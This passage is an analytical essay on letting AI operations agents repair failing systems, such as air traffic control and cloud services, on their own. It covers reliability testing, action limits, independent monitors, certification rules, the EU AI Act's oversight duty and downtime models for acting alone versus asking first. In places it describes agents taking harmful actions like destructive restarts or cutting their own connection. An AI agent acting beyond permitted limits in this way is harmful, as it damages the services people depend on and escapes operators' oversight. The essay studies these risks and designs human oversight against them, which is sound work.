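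The other way is to combine several less reliable programs and multiply their failure rates. This assumes that the programs fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson's experiment had contradicted. Butler and Finelli added that experiments could not confirm independence at such low failure rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems. If a system receives an input only once a month, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same target. A repair program is a slow system, since it acts only when something fails. However, Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone must also decide whether each answer was right. For a repair, that can mean running the system for some time afterwards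 to see whether the damage has gone.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by asking what an assessor should believe after a successful test. An assessor who starts with no firm view of the failure rate, and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing, should put the chance that it survives another *s* hours at:

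*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore one half. To be 99.9% sure that the system will run for the next ten hours without failing, the assessor needs 9,990 hours of failure-free running. An assessor can justify much more confidence only by starting with good reasons for it from outside the test. Requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

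Standards bodies have largely accepted that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends such testing but acknowledges this limit.

Neither paper shows that very reliable software is impossible. A program may be good enough even if nobody can prove that by running it. The arguments also barely apply to modest targets, such as doing no more harm than an engineer would. They matter if somebody proposes unsupervised repair of radar or radio.

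### Relying less on tests

One way to show that self-repair is safe is to prove it mathematically. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the cases somebody tested. Farahbakhsh and colleagues, for example, proved that their redesigned server manager would recover from any shock of a specified kind. But a proof is only useful if the specification is right. Proving that the bank's program follows its calendar rule won't prevent a failure on 29 February if the rule itself omits that date. Nobody can yet prove that a language model will always choose a sensible repair, because nobody can specify exactly what "sensible" means for a failure that hasn't happened.

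Engineers can instead limit what the agent can do. A small program between the agent and the live system might permit a restart of one server at a time, or a return to last week's release, and refuse everything else. This program is simple enough to prove correct, and it limits the damage no matter how often the agent is wrong. *Design for validation* proposes this principle of building systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that engineers can't measure accurately. However, the agent can't use a remedy that engineers haven't permitted in advance. At Roblox, they would have needed to permit switching off a feature that had worked for a day.

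An independent monitor checks each action as the agent proposes it. Suppose testing shows that the agent chooses a harmful action in at most 1 in 1,000 incidents, and engineers are 99% sure, from proof and inspection, that the monitor has no faults. The chance that a harmful action gets through is then at most:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, though it wasn't for Knight and Leveson's programs, which tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A monitor with no faults gives the right answer however difficult the incident is, so only the presence of faults matters, and that was settled before the incident began. But the 99% is a judgement that no test can confirm, and "no faults" means only that the monitor applies its rules correctly. If the rules allow a restart, the monitor will allow it even if it would destroy the only copy of a queue.

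I think limits on actions are the strongest of these replies for ordinary mission-critical systems, because an operator can check them without understanding the agent.

### Where a person has to decide

American air traffic control relies on named people as well as on tests. The FAA's general maintenance handbook, Order 6000.15E (FAA, 2007), requires a qualified specialist to certify certain equipment before it returns to service after a corrective repair, a modification, or an adjustment to any measurement on which certification depends. To certify it, the specialist must judge independently that the equipment can provide its intended service and record that judgement in the maintenance log.

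The specialist chooses the method. It can be a direct measurement, a diagnostic test, a pilot's report that the radio works, or even the absence of an odd smell. The specialist may also certify remotely if the monitoring equipment can verify the necessary measurements, so the rule doesn't always require a drive to the site. (The ban on remote restarts that delayed NATS in 2023 was the company's own.)

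Under the 2007 order, nobody has to certify equipment returning to service if the only action was to restore power, initialise it or reset it. A supervisor program could therefore restart a radar processor without certification. A program could also correct a setting or replace a file, but a person would have to approve the return to service.

The order also limited certification to equipment that directly affects flights, such as systems that show controllers where aircraft are, and exempted "intermediate facilities", including fibre-optic transmission systems. If that exemption still stands, the router that disrupted 17 control centres in November 2026 may not have needed certification, although the order covered the radar and radio services that depended on the network.

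Outsiders can't check this, because the current edition, the FAA's *General Maintenance Handbook for NAS Facilities including Change 1* (2022), is available only on the agency's internal network. A related public order, the FAA's *Air Traffic Organization Technical Operations Training and Personnel Certification* (2022), calls certification "an inherently governmental function", an American legal term for work that government employees must do. Neither a contractor nor a contractor's AI agent could take it over without a change of policy.

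Under the 2022 order, an employee seeking authority to certify a type of equipment must complete a theory requirement, on-the-job training and a practical examination. A training specialist then validates the record, a first-level manager endorses it and a second-level manager grants the authority. Managers review the authority every year, and it becomes inactive if the employee hasn't certified that equipment for two years. The two-year limit is consistent with Bainbridge's argument that skills deteriorate when they aren't used. It would also make it harder for specialists to stay qualified if programs handled most repairs through restarts.

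### Where competence or evidence is enough

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) makes companies that provide air traffic services responsible for the competence of "air traffic safety electronics personnel". The rules, as quoted by the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen (2020), define these people partly by their competence to take equipment out of operation and return it. The company must train them, assess them before they start their duties and keep assessing them afterwards. It must also supervise anyone who hasn't yet passed and make sure that contractors' staff have the same training.

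The definition assumes that people return equipment to service, but the training rules only regulate the competence of whoever does the job. They don't require a person to approve each return. EASA's *Is ATM/ANS personnel covered by Regulation (EU) 2017/373?* refers to the provider's wider duty to have a process for keeping all its staff competent. This part of the law therefore wouldn't stop a European provider from automating a repair, though the provider would have to satisfy its regulator about the change.

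The main standard for software in ground systems is DO-278A, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into six assurance levels by how dangerous a failure would be. At the stricter levels, developers must trace every requirement through to code and tests, control every change and have someone other than the author check the work. The standard requires evidence of how developers built the software, but does not require a human decision during a failure. Its counterpart for aircraft, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes that standard's explanation that existing methods had not produced trustworthy results.

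The American certification rule and DO-278A would treat a program's repairs differently. For a certified radar processor, they would probably work out like this:

| What the program does | FAA certification (2007 wording) | Evidence under DO-278A |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts the software | Not required | Existing evidence still applies |
| Changes a setting that affects certified performance | Required | Existing evidence applies if developers tested that value |
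| Returns to the previous release | Required, if this counts as a modification | Existing evidence applies if it covers that release on the present equipment |
| Installs a newly written patch | Required | Developers must verify the changed code |

A patch that an agent writes at 3 a.m. is the hardest kind of patch to prove safe and to approve under the return-to-service rules. The agent itself would be even harder to approve, because nobody can trace the billions of numbers inside a language model to written requirements.

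### Policy on AI

American officials have promised to keep people in charge of air traffic, but their public statements are about controllers and traffic managers, not the engineers who repair equipment. Duffy said in April 2026 that "we do not replace humans in how we manage the airspace", according to CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. In September the FAA launched SMART, an $875 million AI tool that recommends routes and schedules, starting with three airports around Washington. The head of the company building it told NPR that a human traffic manager always makes the decision, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). Duffy's statement is a political commitment and the company head's describes one product, and a later administration could drop either without changing a rule.

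The launch coincided with an equipment failure at the FAA's Philadelphia facility. A circuit blew, and when staff tried to switch to the backup line, they found that a construction crew had cut it, according to WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). SMART plans traffic and wasn't designed to help with such a failure.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning divides applications into those that assist a person, those that work in a team with a person, and those that act with a high degree of autonomy. It covered only the first two, so it did not cover self-repair, which belongs in the third.

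The EU's AI Act, which applies to many industries, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The act does not generally require a person to approve each action. Remote biometric identification is an exception, as two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

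An agent could therefore act alone under Article 14, as long as someone could effectively supervise it. Such supervision is difficult when the agent finishes in three minutes, for the reasons Bainbridge gave in 1983.

Many AI operations agents may fall outside the duty. The act's high-risk list includes "safety components" of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities. Under the act, these components protect people or the physical infrastructure but aren't needed for the system to function, as with fire-alarm controls in a cloud data centre. An agent that restores a failed email service doesn't obviously qualify. Air traffic control isn't on the list, but the act requires EU authorities to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the aviation safety law again.

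That regulation also postponed the high-risk duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the oversight duty is unchanged. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed, and a system already in service by then generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If an agent is already in service and its maker regularly replaces the underlying model, whether the duties apply may depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant design change.

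## How much self-repair would change availability

Proving self-repair safe is worth the effort only if it would remove a lot of downtime. A short calculation gives a first estimate of how much it would remove and shows what an operator would need to measure.

### A simple model

Suppose an AI operations agent tries to end every incident first, and an on-call engineer takes over if it fails. Let:

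- *t* be the average time the agent spends, whether or not it succeeds;
- *p* be the chance that it restores service;
- *T* be the further time an engineer needs if it doesn't;
- *h* be the chance that the agent's actions do harm;
- *H* be the extra downtime that such harm causes.

The expected downtime per incident is:

*t* + (1 − *p*)*T* + *hH*

Without the agent, the engineer starts at once and the downtime is *T*. The agent therefore helps only if:

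*pT* > *t* + *hH*

The left side is the engineer's time that the agent saves, and the right side is the time the agent costs.

This example uses *t* = 10 minutes, *T* = 60 minutes, *p* = 0.6 and *H* = 600 minutes. These inputs are illustrative, though 0.6 is close to the best agent's pass rate in Incident-Arena. If the agent does harm in 1% of incidents, expected downtime falls from 60 minutes to 10 + 24 + 6 = 40 minutes. If it does harm in 5%, expected downtime rises to 10 + 24 + 30 = 64 minutes. Expected downtime stays at 60 minutes when *h*, the share of incidents in which the agent does harm, is 26/600, or about 4.3%.

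For a service with twelve such incidents a year, cutting the average downtime per incident from 60 minutes to 40 raises availability from 99.86% to 99.91%. An extra nine means a tenfold reduction in downtime, so the average would have to fall to six minutes, which is less time than the agent spends on its own attempt.

The operator controls *t* partly by setting a time limit. Another minute of attempted self-repair adds a minute of downtime if it fails and saves an hour of the engineer's work if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile only while its chance of success exceeds 1 in 60. The operator could also call the engineer immediately, while self-repair continues. That would cut the 40 minutes to 36 if the two never interfered with each other, but it would wake the engineer for every incident.

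### Why the long failures matter most

Suppose eleven of the year's twelve incidents last 20 minutes each and one lasts 500. The total is 720 minutes, so the average is still 60. An agent that ended the eleven short incidents instantly would remove 220 minutes, or 31% of the downtime. Customers would gain more from an agent that halved the long incident, which would remove 250 minutes. Engineers would still welcome the first agent, because it would cut their calls from twelve a year to one.

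The simple model misses this because it gives every incident the same *T*. An agent probably succeeds most often on faults that engineers also fix quickly, and in SREGym the agents did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of fault. Suppose the 60% of incidents that the agent can end would take an engineer 20 minutes, and the other 40% would take 120. The average without an agent is still 60 minutes. With the agent, and harm in 1% of incidents, it is:

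10 + 0.4 × 120 + 6 = 64

The agent now makes the service slightly worse. It saves only 0.6 × 20 = 12 minutes per incident, and its own attempts take ten of those minutes, so it breaks even at a harm rate of 0.33% instead of 4.3%.

However, some long incidents are simple to resolve. The British failure lasted six hours, although the supplier needed only 19 minutes to find the mitigation. An agent could shorten such incidents considerably.

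An agent can also help with a fault it fails to fix by giving the engineer good evidence. If this cut the 120 minutes for hard incidents to 90, average downtime would fall from 64 minutes to 52, the same reduction as ending all the easy incidents. The saving would disappear if the agent's failed attempts had changed the system and confused the engineer.

### Lost practice

The model also assumes that engineers continue to repair failures as quickly as before. In a team of six, each engineer leads two of the twelve incidents a year. If the agent resolves 60% of the incidents, each engineer leads fewer than one a year, and Bainbridge would expect their skills to fade.

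Suppose engineers take *k* times as long both to restore service and to undo the agent's harm. At a 1% harm rate, downtime in the original example is then 10 + 30*k*. The benefit disappears when downtime reaches 60, which would require engineers to take two-thirds longer (*k* = 5/3). A smaller loss of skill would reduce the benefit, and would matter more if the agent left engineers only the hardest incidents.

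Engineers who write and review their own software get practice between incidents, but they are doing less of both. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the code changes. The share reviewed by a human colleague had fallen from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person from about 39% to 21%.

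*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a weaker version of this trend in public AI projects. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of changes from the most heavily automated contributors, down from about 50% in early 2024. For other changes written with AI, the gap in review disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. Neither study measured whether engineers had become slower at diagnosing failures.

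### One model in many places

A harm rate of 1% has different consequences if every company uses the same model. If 1,000 companies have one incident each and the agents' mistakes are independent, about ten companies are harmed, probably on different days. But if one faulty update disrupts all 1,000 on the same morning, and the model misdiagnoses the failure the same way everywhere, all of them may be harmed.

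Even if the long-run harm rate stays at 1%, *H* grows because the companies need the same people's help. Suppose each needs ten hours with a supplier that can help ten customers at a time. A single customer is back in ten hours. If 1,000 customers need help at once, they are back after an average of 505 hours, or about three weeks.

Nobody knows how often agents would fail together like this, but the controlled tests give some reason for concern. Clark and colleagues found that when a disk was failing, two differently built agents blamed the application on every attempt.

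The same problem can arise within one company. He et al. found that the share of changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. If one model writes a change, reviews it and later responds when it fails, the faults that reach customers are the ones the model has already missed twice. Its success rate on those faults may be well below its average. Using different models for the three jobs should help, though Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that it would help less than if the models failed independently.

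### When the agent can't connect

If one incident in five, at random, cuts the agent off from the system, it can't make repairs in those incidents and *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.48. It also does no harm in them, so at the 1% rate the expected downtime is 10 + 31.2 + 4.8 = 46 minutes instead of 40.

But the fifth of incidents that cut the agent off probably last longer than average, because they include network failures like Facebook's in 2021, which lasted for hours and also locked out the engineers. An agent that depends on a model in another company's cloud can also fail when that cloud fails. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping a separate network for emergencies and putting a few simple recovery rules on the equipment itself. They also need an alarm that calls an engineer if the agent has taken no action for a fixed time.

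### More changes, more failures

Total downtime is the model's downtime per incident multiplied by the number of incidents. AI may increase that number because it lets companies change their software much more often. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed changes rose 3.1-fold, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

Suppose that 40% of a service's incidents came from software changes before this growth, roughly the combined share that Rutkowski's thesis gave to code bugs, wrong settings and faulty deployments. If the number of changes rises 3.1 times and an agent cuts the average downtime from 60 minutes to 40, the total depends on how risky each change is:

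| Risk of each change | Number of incidents | Total downtime |
|---|---|---|
| 22% lower than before | 1.56 times | 4% higher |
| The same | 1.84 times | 23% higher |
| 70% higher | 2.71 times | 81% higher |

The first row uses an estimate by He and colleagues that reversals of earlier changes rose 1.4 times per developer while all changes rose 1.8 times. They warn that reversals don't capture every defect or incident. The last row assumes that every change has 1.7 times as many defects, the figure Clark and colleagues quote for AI-generated code compared with human-written code. In all three rows, the extra incidents cancel the agent's benefit.

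That result may be too pessimistic. A failure that starts soon after a change is often easy to fix by reversing the change, so an agent might end more than 60% of the additional incidents. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and most others have probably not tripled the number of changes they make.

Surveys report that AI-written code is already causing failures. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, commissioned a survey of 200 American technology managers in 2026. Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review* reports that 78% had seen more incidents and 82% tied at least one failure in six months to AI-generated code, though 94% rated such code better than human-written code in review. Stokel-Walker's *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) also reports that four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI code.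 InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey for Undo, which also sells tools for finding faults. It found that the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging and understanding it.

These surveys don't show that AI-written code fails more often than other code. In New Relic's survey, two-thirds of managers said AI wrote or substantially rewrote between 51% and 75% of their code each week. Most failures at those companies would involve AI-written code even if it were as reliable as the rest.

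### Which minutes an agent could have saved

The timeline of the British failure of 2023 is detailed enough to compare an agent with simpler remedies. The estimates below assume that the later steps would still have taken 19 minutes to find the mitigation and 89 minutes to restart and test.

| Change | Processing resumes | Minutes saved, out of 355 |
|---|---|---|
| The program keeps its 2018 check for impossible routes | Never stops | 355 |
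| An agent starts at 08:32 and matches the supplier's speed | 10:20 | 247 |
| NATS calls the supplier at 09:06, when it calls the Level 2 engineer | 10:54 | 213 |
| NATS calls the supplier at 10:12, when remote attempts have failed | 12:00 | 147 |
| The Level 2 engineer can do everything remotely | 12:52 | 95 |

An excellent agent could have saved more than four hours, but an early phone call would have saved only 34 minutes less. Either could have restored processing before flight restrictions began at 11:00. NATS believed that its typists could keep up with changes for only about two hours, so the early minutes of the outage mattered far more to passengers than the later ones.

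The agent's row is optimistic because NATS would have had to let the agent read both the processor and the message switch, and move a live flight plan out of a queue. The agent would also have needed the supplier's knowledge. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's panel, even NATS's Level 3 engineer didn't recognise the fault message in the log. The rows for earlier calls are optimistic too, since NATS's own checks had helped the supplier.

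A fixed rule could have automated much of this work. The switch could not set aside a message that it had repeatedly failed to deliver. If it had set the message aside after the second failure, the Level 1 engineer's restart at 08:59 would probably have worked. The supplier told the panel that the system must not lose messages, because later updates can go wrong if the original plan is missing. The switch would therefore have had to keep the plan and alert staff to handle it and any updates by hand.

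The time spent on diagnosis and the time spent on repair are harder to separate in the American failure of November 2026, because ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) has no entry for when engineers found the two sites flooding the network. Duffy said the stop could have ended sooner if L3Harris had identified and isolated the router faster, according to Newsday's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (2026).

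An agent that isolated both sites in the 18 minutes between the first instability and the ground stop might have made the stop unnecessary. But the flood exceeded 200 connection attempts a second, so an ordinary alarm that ranked sites by traffic might have found the sites just as quickly. A fixed limit on attempts from each site might have contained the flood without any diagnosis. An agent would also have had to send its commands across the overloaded network. A remote login would probably have saved little time, because a technician was already at the site in El Dorado.

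Better testing could have prevented all of the downtime. If Bedford's account is right, checking the fibre line after the failed attempt in October would have revealed the fault. If the routers were incompatible, as L3Harris says, the company needed to test old and new models together on a faulty line. In a memo quoted by ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), Duffy listed possible failings in testing, installation, and monitoring and response. Testing and installation come before a failure starts, when an on-call agent has nothing to repair.

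L3Harris, which disputes parts of Duffy's account, promised to invest in better monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). Duffy suggested that another telecommunications company might help monitor the network, MeriTalk reported. Testing could still catch problems before most of the installed routers enter service, because L3Harris had told lawmakers that only 69 of the 400 were in operation, according to FedScoop.

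### Acting alone or asking first

Supporters of autonomy can point out that the model undervalues speed because it gives every minute of an outage the same weight. At Amazon in 2025, a repair within a few minutes might have prevented most of the disruption, and no engineer can reliably wake up and approve an action that quickly. An agent also monitors every alert without tiring and doesn't have to travel to a site such as Swanwick. Requiring approval would effectively rule out using an agent for a service that must recover in 79 seconds.

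Approval has a price that an operator can estimate. If it adds *w* minutes to each incident and lowers the harm rate from *h* to *h*′, it reduces downtime only when:

(*h* − *h*′)*H* > *w*

If *H* is 600 minutes and the wait for approval is 15 minutes, approval must prevent harm in at least 2.5% of incidents to make up for the delay. If the agent would do harm in only 1% of incidents, even a perfect reviewer couldn't prevent enough of it to justify the wait.

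One argument for requiring approval is that operators seldom know *h*. By the rule of three, about 70 harmless repairs would show that *h* was below the original break-even rate of 4.3%, which would take about six years at twelve incidents a year. If the agent mainly ends easy incidents and the limit is 0.33%, the operator needs about 900 harmless repairs, which would take 75 years. A person can also refuse an action that could do harm that can't be expressed in *H*, such as deleting the only copy of patients' records.

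How much approval helps depends on how carefully the reviewer checks each action. In a study by He and colleagues, when reviewers' workload doubled, the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. If an engineer at 3 a.m. catches only one harmful action in five, requiring approval for an agent with a 5% harm rate saves six minutes of downtime but adds 15.

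### Acting alone only where the action can be undone

An operator can require approval only for actions that would be hard to reverse. Suppose half of the agent's actions can be undone, so that a mistake costs 20 minutes, while a mistake in the other half costs 1,180. The average *H* is still 600. Suppose also that a reviewer takes 15 minutes and catches four harmful actions in five. The expected downtime in minutes is then:

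| Design | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer works without an agent | 60 | 60 |
| Agent always acts alone | 40 | 64 |
| Engineer approves every action | 50 | 55 |
| Engineer approves only actions that can't be undone | 43 | 48 |

The mixed design is three minutes slower than full autonomy if the agent is good, and 16 minutes faster if the agent is poor. That makes the design attractive to an operator who doesn't yet know how good the agent is.

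The difficulty is deciding which repairs can be undone. A restart destroys anything held only in memory, even though it looks harmless. A rollback may not recover data that has been rewritten. Even a reversible command can cut the connection needed to reverse it, as happened at Facebook in 2021.

An operator can handle some of these cases by having the equipment undo a change automatically unless a person or an independent health check confirms within five minutes that the change worked. Some routers already do this. The timer has to run on the equipment itself so that it still works if the change cuts the network. Limiting each action to one server or region keeps the damage small while the timer runs.

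Another design gives the engineer a veto. The agent announces its plan, waits two minutes and proceeds unless somebody objects. This is much faster than waiting for approval, but it protects the system only when a capable person is watching, so it works better in a staffed control room than when the engineer is asleep at home.

The two air traffic failures would test any such rule. Moving the Los Angeles flight plan into a separate queue was easy to undo, and an agent might reasonably have done it alone, as long as staff knew the plan was missing. Blocking a radio site was also easy to undo, but controllers could lose contact with aircraft during the block, and restoring the connection five minutes later might be too late. An agent should therefore need a controller's agreement before blocking a site.
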